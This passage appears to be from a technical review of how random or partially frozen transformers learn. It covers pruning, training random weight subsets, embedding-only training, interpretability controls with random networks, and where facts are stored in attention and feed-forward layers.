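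The interpretation is even weaker for winning tickets, because their masks come from a network that has already learned the task, and their weights then have to be trained on it again. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training succeeds by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork. The starting values would then matter, but they could make some solutions easier to reach without containing any information about the task.

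Selection can also leave the network dense. A transformer with trained embeddings and random blocks can confine its signals to a useful subspace without deleting any weights.

### Pruning trained language models

In a pretrained language model, the weight values do contain knowledge, and pruning shows which abilities survive when some weights are removed. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how pruning affects recalling facts from training and using information in the prompt. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters with an algorithm that chooses which weights to remove so as to preserve each layer's outputs, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. They measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

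The models could lose at most 30% to 40% of their weights, depending on the dataset, and still answer trivia questions with no supporting text. The limit rose to 50% to 60% when the prompt included a passage with the answer. It was 70% when the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the model's training, so that the model had to rely on the prompt. The models could also lose 60% to 70% of their weights and still learn a simple classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt. Making the rule much harder did not change the pattern, so the result was not just due to the rule being easy.

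Models that were small from the start showed the same difference. Going from a 30-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion one from the same family reduced fact recall by more than 5%, but a 6.7-billion model was still nearly as good at answering from a passage. This makes it less likely that the loss of facts was peculiar to the pruning algorithm. Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing facts takes a number of parameters proportional to the number of independent facts, while learning from the prompt relies on a smaller, general-purpose mechanism. The counting argument supports this, since a network with fewer weights has room for fewer arbitrary facts.

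In one model, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced trivia accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while both hurt the model's ability to learn from the prompt about equally. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers store facts. But the model has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the feed-forward test also removed about twice as many weights.

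### Fine-tuning a random subset

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, made a random choice among learned weights, whereas a supermask is a learned choice among random ones. They picked a tiny fraction of the weights in pretrained language models at random and trained only those on a new task, freezing the other weights at their pretrained values instead of deleting them. They compared this with training every weight and with LoRA, a standard method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The table shows average scores on 11 language tasks.

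| Weights trained | 125-million-parameter model | 1.3-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA (0.05% to 0.24%) | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, 0.001% is about 130,000 weights, and training only those lowered performance by less than one point. The method needed very large learning rates, up to 0.1, because a few weights have to change a lot to have the same effect as smaller changes to many. Earlier researchers had treated random masks as a poor baseline, and Xu and Zhang attribute the difference in results mainly to the learning rate.

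Xu and Zhang credit the pretrained model for the result and say that so few trainable weights would not have enough capacity for pretraining itself. The small size of the tasks supports this. Each had only 1,000 training examples, so the labels for a yes-or-no task contain at most 1,000 bits. Thousands of weights can easily store that much, but 0.001% of the smallest model is only 1,250 weights, and training that few lowered the score by more than five points. The gap between training all the weights and training a few also grew with more data. When Xu and Zhang trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on all 27,300 examples of a reading-comprehension task, accuracy was 81.2% with every weight trained, 80.1% with a random 0.1% and 72.2% with 0.001%. Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, have since proposed training a random subset as a simple alternative to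 LoRA.

Reinforcement learning is an even clearer example of why it is risky to locate a skill by the weights that changed. In this kind of fine-tuning, a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it typically changes only 5% to 30% of the weights. Training just those weights from the start, with the rest frozen, produced almost exactly the same final model and did at least as well on every task tested. This shows that changing those weights is enough to add the skill, but not that the skill has to go there.

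But Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that training a random 1% of a model's weights can work about as well as training all of them. They trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on sorting names, using rewards for correct answers. In each setting they tried 20 random selections of weights, and nearly all matched or beat training the full model. Any two selections had only about 1% of their weights in common, as chance would predict, so no small set of shared weights could explain the result. Performance held up reasonably well down to about 0.05% of the weights and dropped sharply at 0.01%. Training was also less reliable, with more runs collapsing than when all the weights were trained.

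Adewuyi and colleagues explain this by arguing that each reinforcement-learning step changes the model's behavior only slightly, along a few directions in weight space (about 44 in one case, by their estimate). If each direction involves small changes to many weights, almost any large enough random subset can produce the same change in behavior. The theory doesn't fully explain the threshold, because the smaller model's performance broke down with about 49,000 trainable weights, roughly a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

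Ordinary reinforcement learning may still favor particular weights, but a chosen subset's success doesn't show that its weights are special unless the subset beats a random one of the same size. With the same number of trainable weights, training a random subset spread across the whole model outperformed training weights only in the first layer or only in the last on every task.

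## Transformers in which only the embeddings are trained

A supermask extracts a useful function from a random network by deleting some of its weights. Another approach deletes none of them and trains only the parts that encode inputs and decode outputs. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas left the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding table. The embeddings included position embeddings, which are vectors added to the token embeddings to mark each token's position.

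### Four algorithmic tasks

The main tests used transformers with two layers and four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers from 0 to 198 and give the remainder after dividing by 199. Training used 95% of the possible pairs, and testing used the rest.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then a repeat of one marker, and output the value that followed it. Trained transformers often solve this with an induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next.
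- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written with the last digit first.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table shows median test accuracy over ten runs, in percent. Width is the number of entries in each token's vector.

| Task | Only embeddings and unembedding trained, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 | Everything trained, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 |
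|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

The wide random transformers solved every task. The fully trained networks scored 92.3% on one task, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to imperfect training settings. A fully trained LSTM of the same width scored only 53% on decimal addition. At width 16, the random transformers did much worse than the trained ones on most tasks, so a random network again needs extra width to make up for its untrained weights.

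Zhong and Andreas then froze some of the embeddings too, at width 1,024.

| Task | Token and position embeddings only | Unembedding only | Token embeddings and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 17.7 | 98.5 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 27.3 | 48.5 |
| Modular addition, training pairs | 68.3 | 47.9 | 100.0 |
| Modular addition, new pairs | 1.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 |

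Training only the unembedding, as in the reservoir design, worked worst, with accuracy on new sums no better than guessing. Training only the input embeddings was enough for three of the four tasks. Unlike a readout, trained input vectors can change which features the frozen layers compute. Freezing the position embeddings hurt decimal addition most, presumably because the task requires lining up the digits of two numbers.

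Parenthesis balancing is the weakest of the four tests, because a baseline without text-dependent attention weights scored 97% on it. In this baseline, each position summed everything before it. It scored only 18% on the needle task and 26% on decimal addition.

The solutions resembled those in fully trained networks. On the needle task, one head linked each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer linked the final marker to the matching value. For modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, which lets a network add them by adding angles, as on a clock face.

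### Subspace selection

How can trained embeddings control layers that never change? Suppose each token's embedding has two entries, and a frozen attention head scores the match between tokens (p₁, p₂) and (q₁, q₂) as

0.3·p₁q₁ − 1.1·p₁q₂ + 0.8·p₂q₁ + 0.2·p₂q₂

If both embeddings are (1, 0), the score is 0.3. If training moves the second to (0, −1), the score rises to 1.1; if it moves it to (0, 1) instead, the score falls to −1.1. Training thus determines how strongly one token attends to the other without changing the head's four random coefficients.

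Zhong and Andreas call the general version "subspace selection". Training adjusts the embeddings so that the network's activations stay mostly within a low-dimensional subspace where the random layers already compute the required function.

A rough count suggests why there can be only a few such directions. Choosing k directions in a space of width d provides k·d adjustable numbers. Requiring m random matrices to all act on those directions in a prescribed way imposes about m·k² conditions. With d = 1,024 and m = 12, 10 directions give 10,240 adjustable numbers for 1,200 conditions, while 200 directions give 204,800 adjustable numbers, too few for the 480,000 conditions.

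Zhong and Andreas tested this idea by measuring how much of the variation in the internal vectors lay along the ten directions in which they varied most. In random transformers doing modular addition, these ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation at the embeddings, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. If the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 directions, any ten would account for about 1%. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3%, so the network did not rely on a small set of units, as a sparse subnetwork would.

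This evidence is only suggestive, because the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones the network uses to compute. Fully trained networks also concentrated their signals, and on the needle task they did so more than the random ones. Zhong and Andreas also argue theoretically that a few directions can be enough. For modular addition, a two-layer transformer needs at most six.

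Their circuit-imitation test is more direct, because it controls how many directions a task needs. They generated a small random transformer as the target, then trained only the embeddings of a different random transformer to reproduce the target's output probabilities on random sequences of 40 tokens. The target's width ranged from 4 to 128. The error rose sharply as the width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, and fully trained transformers did much better. Since the target was also a transformer, the type of computation can't have been the obstacle. Random transformers apparently have trouble with any function that needs many directions at once.

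### Memorizing facts and writing stories

Arbitrary facts are a different kind of test, because no random layer could already contain them. Zhong and Andreas took two sets of 512 numbers and assigned every pair, with one number from each set, a random answer from 512 options. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, and each answer takes log₂512 = 9 bits, so the table contains 2,359,296 bits. They trained two-layer transformers of width 128 to memorize the table.

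| | Everything trained | Only embeddings and unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recalled | 80.54% | 4.53% |
| Bits memorized (share recalled × 2,359,296) | 1,900,177 | 106,876 |
| Trained parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

Freezing the inner layers removed 60% of the trainable parameters but 94% of the memory. Having fewer trainable parameters explains only part of this loss, because each remaining one also stored about a seventh as much as before.

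The estimate of 0.41 bits per trained parameter may be too high, because it counts nine bits for every right answer even though nothing marks which of the network's answers are right. By a standard result in information theory, reaching 4.53% accuracy requires only about 0.14 bits per trained parameter, while reaching 80.54% requires about 2.6.

The form of the facts probably matters. Each answer belongs to a pair of numbers, so neither number's embedding can contain it alone, and the frozen layers have to combine the two vectors correctly for all 512 partners. A fact about a single token would be much easier to store in an embedding. A recall rate below 5% is weak support for Zhong and Andreas's conclusion that embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge in memorization tasks.

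Language requires both facts and procedures. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fully trained transformers reached a loss of 1.35, and a random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64. These losses correspond to choosing among about 4 and 14 equally likely tokens at each step, respectively. The random transformer had about 10 million trained parameters but did only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Random transformers did better with two layers than with four.

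Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. When it continued an opening about a boy named Max and his tower of blocks, the tower fell down and Max hurt his knee, but the story then drifted into sentences such as "Max didn't want to get away." The model had still learned to stay on topic and keep referring to Max.

### Do the embeddings do all the learning?

Zhong and Andreas argue that a random transformer can already perform the algorithmic tasks and only needs a suitable encoding. But a good enough encoding might itself perform most of the computation.

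That is unlikely for parenthesis balancing. The task has only four tokens, and with the position embeddings frozen, the network scored 100% with 8,192 trained parameters and more than 25 million frozen ones. The trained parameters are too few to list the answers for all sequences of up to 60 parentheses, so the frozen layers must be carrying out some procedure. The objection is stronger for modular addition, because arranging 199 numbers in circles is a large part of the solution and the frozen layers only have to combine two points.

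The frozen layers provide a general ability to compare positions and copy information between them. As with supermasks, the skills themselves did not exist in the random weights in any useful sense. Zhong and Andreas consistently got perfect accuracy across ten random draws, so the result did not depend on a particular draw, and one draw could presumably serve all four tasks with different embeddings. Whether fully trained transformers develop their skills in the same way is still an open question.

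### Freezing the embeddings instead

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, did the reverse, freezing the input embeddings and training the rest of the model. Many people think a language model stores word meanings in its input embeddings, so Bochkov replaced them with vectors that contain no word meanings. The method draws each token's characters as a black-and-white image, resizes it to 32 × 32 pixels, and turns the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers using principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its main directions of variation.

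A model with 500 million parameters had nearly identical loss curves with frozen and trainable embeddings. The later layers can therefore learn what words mean even when the input represents only what the words look like. The input table doesn't have to provide much information, since 16 bits are enough to tell 65,536 tokens apart, as Bochkov (2026) points out in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*.

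The images contained useful information, since tokens with similar spellings look alike. When Bochkov used images of random noise instead, a smaller model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

Bochkov also reports that frozen embeddings improved reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% and the one with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. Guessing would score 25%, so neither model showed any ability to answer the questions. Bochkov suggests that trainable embeddings did worse because they have to represent both spelling and meaning, and the two interfere, but the gap may only reflect how often each model gave a valid answer.

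A transformer can learn a good deal with either its embeddings or its inner layers frozen, and neither experiment shows where ordinary training puts knowledge. But freezing the input embeddings hardly affected the loss, while freezing the inner layers nearly doubled it on TinyStories. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differed, and because Bochkov froze only the input table, so the output layer could still learn which tokens are alike.

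### Prompting a random transformer

If the embeddings are frozen along with the inner layers, only the prompt can vary. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a fully random transformer with one attention layer can still approximate any function in a broad class, given the right prompt. They use a soft prompt, a list of vectors that can take any values and need not correspond to words.

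The proof makes attention imitate an old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given n examples xᵢ with known answers yᵢ, the method predicts the answer for a new input x as a weighted average in which nearby examples count most:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ·yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

The number h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Suppose the answer is 10 at x = 0 and 20 at x = 1, with h = 0.5. At x = 0.25, the two examples have weights of 0.88 and 0.32, and the prediction is 12.7.

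Attention also computes a weighted average, with weights that are exponentials of match scores. Hsu and Lai therefore construct one prompt vector pᵢ for each example, chosen so that its match score with any query x is x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h² and its contribution to the output is yᵢ. This omits the term −‖x‖²/2h², which is the same for every example and cancels out of the average. These conditions are linear equations in the entries of pᵢ, and if the vector is long enough, random weights make them solvable with probability 1. The query also attends to itself, which would distort the average, so Hsu and Lai add a constant β to every prompt vector's score, reducing the query's relative weight by a factor of e^β.

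For each example, the prompt contains one vector that encodes both the example and its answer. All the information about the function is therefore in the prompt, and the random network provides a way to compare and average. The prompt solves equations specific to one random network, so it would not work with another.

Storing knowledge this way can take a very long prompt. At the proven rate, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many prompt vectors for smooth enough functions of 2 variables, and about a million times as many for functions of 10. Hsu and Lai describe pretraining as optional in this mathematical sense, but their result moves the knowledge from the weights to the prompt without reducing the amount needed.

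### Random networks as a control for interpretability tools

If a random transformer contains no learned knowledge, a tool for finding learned knowledge should find much less in it than in a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal vectors into understandable parts.

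A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The strength of each direction is called a latent, and most latents are zero for any given vector. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a description of it, such as "terms related to measurements". A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

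Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with their untrained starting versions and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, the interpretability scores of trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Among the smallest models, though, random versions scored lower than trained ones, consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate random from trained one-layer transformers.

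In an ordinary random transformer, the word "Paris" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers keep it distinguishable from other words. The control suggests that this is why an autoencoder can find a latent that is active for "Paris" and can be described accurately. Most latents in the random models did respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but the interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

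In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter summarized replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. According to the summary, the results were valid but partly due to the method of generating and scoring the descriptions. The commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

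If an interpretability method gives the same result on trained and random networks, that result may still be accurate, but it can't be evidence of learning. For example, finding a "Paris" latent in the twelfth layer of a trained model doesn't show that the layer stores facts about Paris, because a random twelfth layer might produce one too. The useful evidence for locating learned knowledge is the difference between the trained and random results.

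Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with constrained random parts did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts such as which country Paris is in (0.73 against 0.72). They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features of varying frequency. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth type recovered 43% of the features.

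The near ties are less striking because the best-performing baseline was not fully random. Each dictionary direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction, whereas two unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. As in lazy training, training can achieve a lot while keeping each direction close to its random start. With the dictionary completely frozen, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, and in one comparison the share of variance reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

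In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders and found that two of its measures should not be used and that the others were noisy. A tie on a noisy measure may mean only that the measure can't detect a difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

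Other measures do distinguish learned structure from random structure. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared autoencoders trained in the same way on a small language model and on a random copy of it. A geometric measure of the autoencoders' dictionaries was close to its theoretical minimum for the random copy and higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested. The comparison covered only one pair of models.

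*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used autoencoder latents to match symbols in sources such as knowledge graphs and formal mathematics. A random dictionary with the same number of directions, and nearly the same average number active at once, performed worse than the autoencoder's learned one. The control was imperfect because 11% of the random directions were never active in the sample used to set it up.

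## Freezing attention or feed-forward layers to find where facts are stored

The random transformers of Zhong and Andreas memorized few arbitrary facts, but their attention and feed-forward layers were both frozen, so the result can't show which of the two matters for memory. Dong and colleagues froze them separately. They started from Llama, a widely used transformer design, and compared four versions:

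- **Standard:** all weights train.
- **Frozen-QK:** the query and key weights keep their random starting values, and everything else trains.
- **Frozen-MLP:** the feed-forward layers keep their random starting values, and everything else trains.
- **MixiT** (for "Mixing Transformer"): a fixed random matrix replaces the attention pattern, and everything else trains.

Of the four, only MixiT has an attention pattern that ignores the text.

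### Retrieval with random query and key weights

Two of the tasks require looking something up in the text. Retrieval is the needle-in-a-haystack test with up to 30 pairs. In k-hop induction, the network must repeat the lookup k times. Given the sequence a d c a d a and k = 2, the network starts at the final a, finds the previous a, moves to the d that follows it, finds the previous d, and answers with the token that follows it, c.

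| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| k-hop induction, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text, loss per token | 2.78 | 3.07 | – | 3.73 |
| Educational web pages, loss per token | 3.05 | 3.16 | – | 4.08 |

Frozen-QK came within about three points of the standard model on both lookup tasks, though its accuracy fell sooner as the lists grew longer. MixiT failed at retrieval. It scored 11%, while picking one of the listed values at random would score about 13% on lists of 1 to 30 pairs.

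The attention patterns of a Frozen-QK model trained on retrieval showed an induction head. In the first layer, each token attended to the one before it, and in the second, the final marker attended to the correct value. The second layer's matching rule is random, but the first layer can learn to produce vectors that work with it, much as trained embeddings do.

For example, suppose the first layer leaves a note (q₁, q₂) at each position to record which token came just before. A frozen head in the second layer scores the current token (p₁, p₂) against each note as

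0.3·p₁q₁ − 1.1·p₁q₂ + 0.8·p₂q₁ + 0.2·p₂q₂

Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1). If the notes are plain copies of these vectors, a current B scores 0.8 against a position that follows an A and 0.2 against one that follows a B, so the head attends most to the wrong position. But the first layer's value and output weights can learn to compensate for the random weights by writing (0.3, −1.1) after an A and (0.8, 0.2) after a B. A current A then scores 1.30 against the right position and 0.02 against the wrong one, while a current B scores 0.68 and 0.02.

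MixiT can't do this, because its attention pattern is fixed, and changing the vectors can't redirect it to wherever the earlier occurrence is. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with random query and key weights, given enough heads, can approximate any continuous function of the current and earlier tokens over a bounded range of inputs. The proof doesn't extend to MixiT, because its mixing step is linear in its input.

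On Wikipedia text, the losses in the table correspond to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens for the standard model, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. A transformer can therefore learn most of what it needs for language modeling without training its queries and keys, as long as its attention pattern can change with the text. This comparison leaves out Frozen-MLP, so it doesn't show how much language modeling depends on trained feed-forward layers.

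Some tasks don't need an attention pattern that responds to the input. MixiT classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for the standard model, and it was perfect at ten-digit addition. Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task requires looking things up in context. By that test, classifying a review requires little more than knowing which words it contains.

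### Why random transformers fail with depth

Zhong and Andreas had noticed that random transformers modeled language better with two layers than with four. Dong and colleagues found a much sharper decline on ten-digit addition as layers were added. When they trained only the embeddings and unembedding, accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight and 23% with 16.

They attribute this to representation collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become more alike. An untrained head tends to give many positions similar match scores, so it adds something close to the sequence's average to every position. If each layer moved every vector a tenth of the way toward that average, the differences between positions would shrink to 81% of their original size after two layers and to 19% after 16. In random transformers processing Wikipedia text, the covariance between different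 tokens' final vectors was 25 times as high with 32 layers as with two.

MixiT's covariance hardly changed with depth, and its addition accuracy stayed at 100% with 16 layers. Its mixing matrix preserves each position's own vector and adds the other positions' vectors with random weights that sum to zero, so the vectors don't drift toward a common average. However, MixiT's feed-forward and value weights were trained and may also have helped keep the tokens distinct, so these results don't isolate the effect of the mixing matrix.

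### How much memory each kind of freezing costs

To test memorization of arbitrary facts, Dong and colleagues used the same test as Zhong and Andreas, with 262,144 random answers. The table's last column gives the stricter estimate, which counts only the information needed to reach each accuracy.

| Model | Answers recalled | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter | Stricter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
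| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 | 1.92 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 | 1.85 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 | 0.67 |

The paper's prose gives the 1.13 to Frozen-QK, but the accuracies and parameter counts show that it belongs to Frozen-MLP.

Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced recall the most, but it also halved the number of trained parameters. At the standard model's rate of 2.98 bits per trained parameter, the remaining 394,880 could have stored half the answers. Frozen-MLP recalled 19%, about 31 points below what its size predicts. Frozen-QK lost only 8% of its trained parameters, which predicts 92% recall, but it recalled 69%, a shortfall of 23 points. The two models' recall differs by 50 points, but by only about 8 after adjusting for size. Both shortfalls may be underestimates, because the standard model recalled every answer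 and might have been able to memorize a larger table.

Training the queries and keys probably lets the other weights store more by changing how attention combines the two numbers in a pair. The query and key weights are unlikely to have stored the 31% of answers missing in Frozen-QK, because these 66,048 weights would each have had to hold 11 bits, nearly four times the average. Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorizing, with help from attention. In a separate comparison, presumably with larger networks, Frozen-QK and MixiT also reached 100%, so learned queries and keys make memorization more efficient but aren't essential to it.

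### Old feed-forward weights with new attention weights

These results show what a network can do without. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* tested where a trained network stores its memories by combining weights from two stages of training. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to memorize random sequences of 100 bits, then replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training. By the end, the model recalled the new sequences and had forgotten the old ones. A hybrid of the final attention weights and the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch recalled the old sequences at a rate above chance, without further training.

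The old feed-forward weights must therefore have contained information about the old sequences, and the model could still retrieve some of it using attention weights that had since trained on different data. But above-chance recall is a modest standard. The paper also doesn't report results for old attention weights paired with new feed-forward weights, so attention may have stored part of the old sequences too.

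What the attention weights learned seems mostly general. When the model read sequences it had never seen, a simple classifier could identify the sequence from the attention output more than 80% of the time, but from the feed-forward output less than 50% of the time. The researchers also copied the model at intervals during training, froze each copy's attention weights, and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Later copies memorized these sequences better. Their feed-forward weights had also trained for longer, which may have helped, but copies also tended to memorize better when the classifier could more accurately tell sequences apart from their attention output.

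*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* offers similar evidence from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which could memorize frequently repeated passages with its attention frozen at learned values. The researchers also trained only the attention weights, and they conclude that verbatim memorization needs trainable feed-forward layers. Again, the two conditions differed in the number of trainable weights, because the feed-forward layers contained 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads 17%.

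Another of their experiments suggests a less clear division. They compared a model that had memorized certain passages with a control that had continued training without them. The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens, so predicting those didn't require memorization. For the rest, the researchers copied internal signals from the memorizing model into the control, one layer at a time. In most layers, the control's own attention or feed-forward weights could then produce the memorized token in more than half of the cases where the memorizing model's weights could. Recall evidently relied heavily on general language skills. The clearest exceptions were feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, where the memorizing model's weights probably did store something about the passages.

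### How a weight matrix can store facts

A simple mechanism, called an associative or Hebbian memory, explains how one set of weights can store many facts. Each fact links a key vector k, such as the internal representation of "France", to a value vector v, such as that of "Paris". The matrix is a sum of products:

W = v₁·k₁ᵀ + v₂·k₂ᵀ + … + v_F·k_Fᵀ

Multiplying W by a query q gives v₁·(k₁·q) + … + v_F·(k_F·q), a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query. The answer is the value vector with the largest inner product with this sum. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the sum for the query k₁ is just v₁. But a space of d dimensions can contain at most d perpendicular keys, so any additional keys must overlap with others.

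Four countries and their languages show the effect of overlap. Let the keys be

- Spain: ½·(1, 1, 1, 1)
- Portugal: ½·(1, 1, 1, −1)
- Brazil: ½·(1, 1, −1, 1)
- Angola: ½·(1, −1, 1, 1)

The vectors for Portugal, Brazil and Angola each have an inner product of 0.5 with the vector for Spain. Suppose the value vectors for Spanish and Portuguese are perpendicular and have length 1. If the matrix stores only Spain and Portugal, a query for Spain gives Spanish a score of 1 and Portuguese a score of 0.5, so the result is correct. Adding Brazil raises the score for Portuguese to 1, a tie. Adding Angola raises it to 1.5, so the memory wrongly returns Portuguese. The fact about Spain is still in the sum, but interference from the other facts outweighs it.

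Random keys in high dimensions overlap much less, typically by about 1/√d, and the overlaps are as often negative as positive. For fact i and a wrong answer j, *MLPs are Hebbians* divides the right answer's lead into a signal and the interference from other facts. If every fact has its own value vector, the lead in this simple memory is

(vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ + Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)·v_t × (k_t·kᵢ)

where the sum covers every other fact t. With random vectors of length 1, the signal is close to 1 and the interference has a typical size of √(2F)/d. For d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, that is 0.14. Even the worst of the roughly 100 million comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one should then come out correctly, if only just. With a million facts the typical interference is 1.4, larger than the signal, and most answers will be wrong. The matrix can therefore hold many more facts than it has dimensions, but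 the number it can hold is limited by its million weights.

### Building a feed-forward layer from a list of facts

A group at Stanford has used this idea to build feed-forward layers that store chosen facts. In the 2026 version, as Garcia, Liu and colleagues explain in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, the layer first computes

φ(x) = (A·x) ⊙ (G·x)

where A and G are random matrices with m rows each and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An output matrix B, which is the sum of the products v·φ(k)ᵀ up to a constant factor, then turns φ(x) into the answer. This is a random-feature model whose readout, B, the researchers calculate directly from the list of facts, without gradient descent.

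The random layer helps because the inner product φ(k)·φ(q) approximates the square of k·q, again up to a constant. Squaring shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones. In the language example, each overlap of 0.5 becomes 0.25, so a query for Spain gives Spanish a score of 1 and Portuguese 0.75, and the answer is right again. Widening the layer improves the approximation and leaves room for more facts.

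*MLPs are Hebbians* proves that such a layer can store F facts with a number of weights proportional to F·log F when the keys and values point evenly in all directions. No layer that holds a fixed number of bits per weight can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because a list that gives each of F keys one of F possible answers contains F·log₂F bits. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, and limiting their precision adds another logarithmic factor to the total number of bits. Vectors inside real language models tend to cluster, which requires more weights.

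*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, from 2025, had reached the same F·log F scaling with a different design. The first part of its layer maps each key to a short code of about log F numbers, and a random matrix expands the code into an approximation of the value. Both designs store facts efficiently with different arrangements of weights, so we can't tell how a trained layer recalls facts just from finding that it does.

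Layers trained by gradient descent are still more compact. The 2025 layers needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones, and the best 2026 layers, which also fit A and G to the facts, needed 6 to 10 times as many. *MLPs are Hebbians* proves that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten as an associative memory with a suitable measure of similarity. The "values" in this form are whatever the layer already outputs, so the theorem applies equally to a layer of random weights and can't show that a trained layer has stored facts.

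### Using and swapping these layers inside a transformer

In a transformer, attention has to find the key in the surrounding text, and it usually passes an imperfect copy to the feed-forward layer. According to Garcia and colleagues, the layer still returns the right fact if the error is below about √(d/(F·log F)). With vectors of d = 1,000 numbers and F = 10,000 facts, that is roughly a tenth of the key's length, ignoring constants. *MLPs are Hebbians* tested this by placing frozen fact-storing layers in a transformer. A layer that answered every query correctly when given exact keys was not reliable in the transformer until the right answers scored well above the others. The 2025 paper found that adjusting the value vectors let a layer store more facts but made them harder for the transformer to use.

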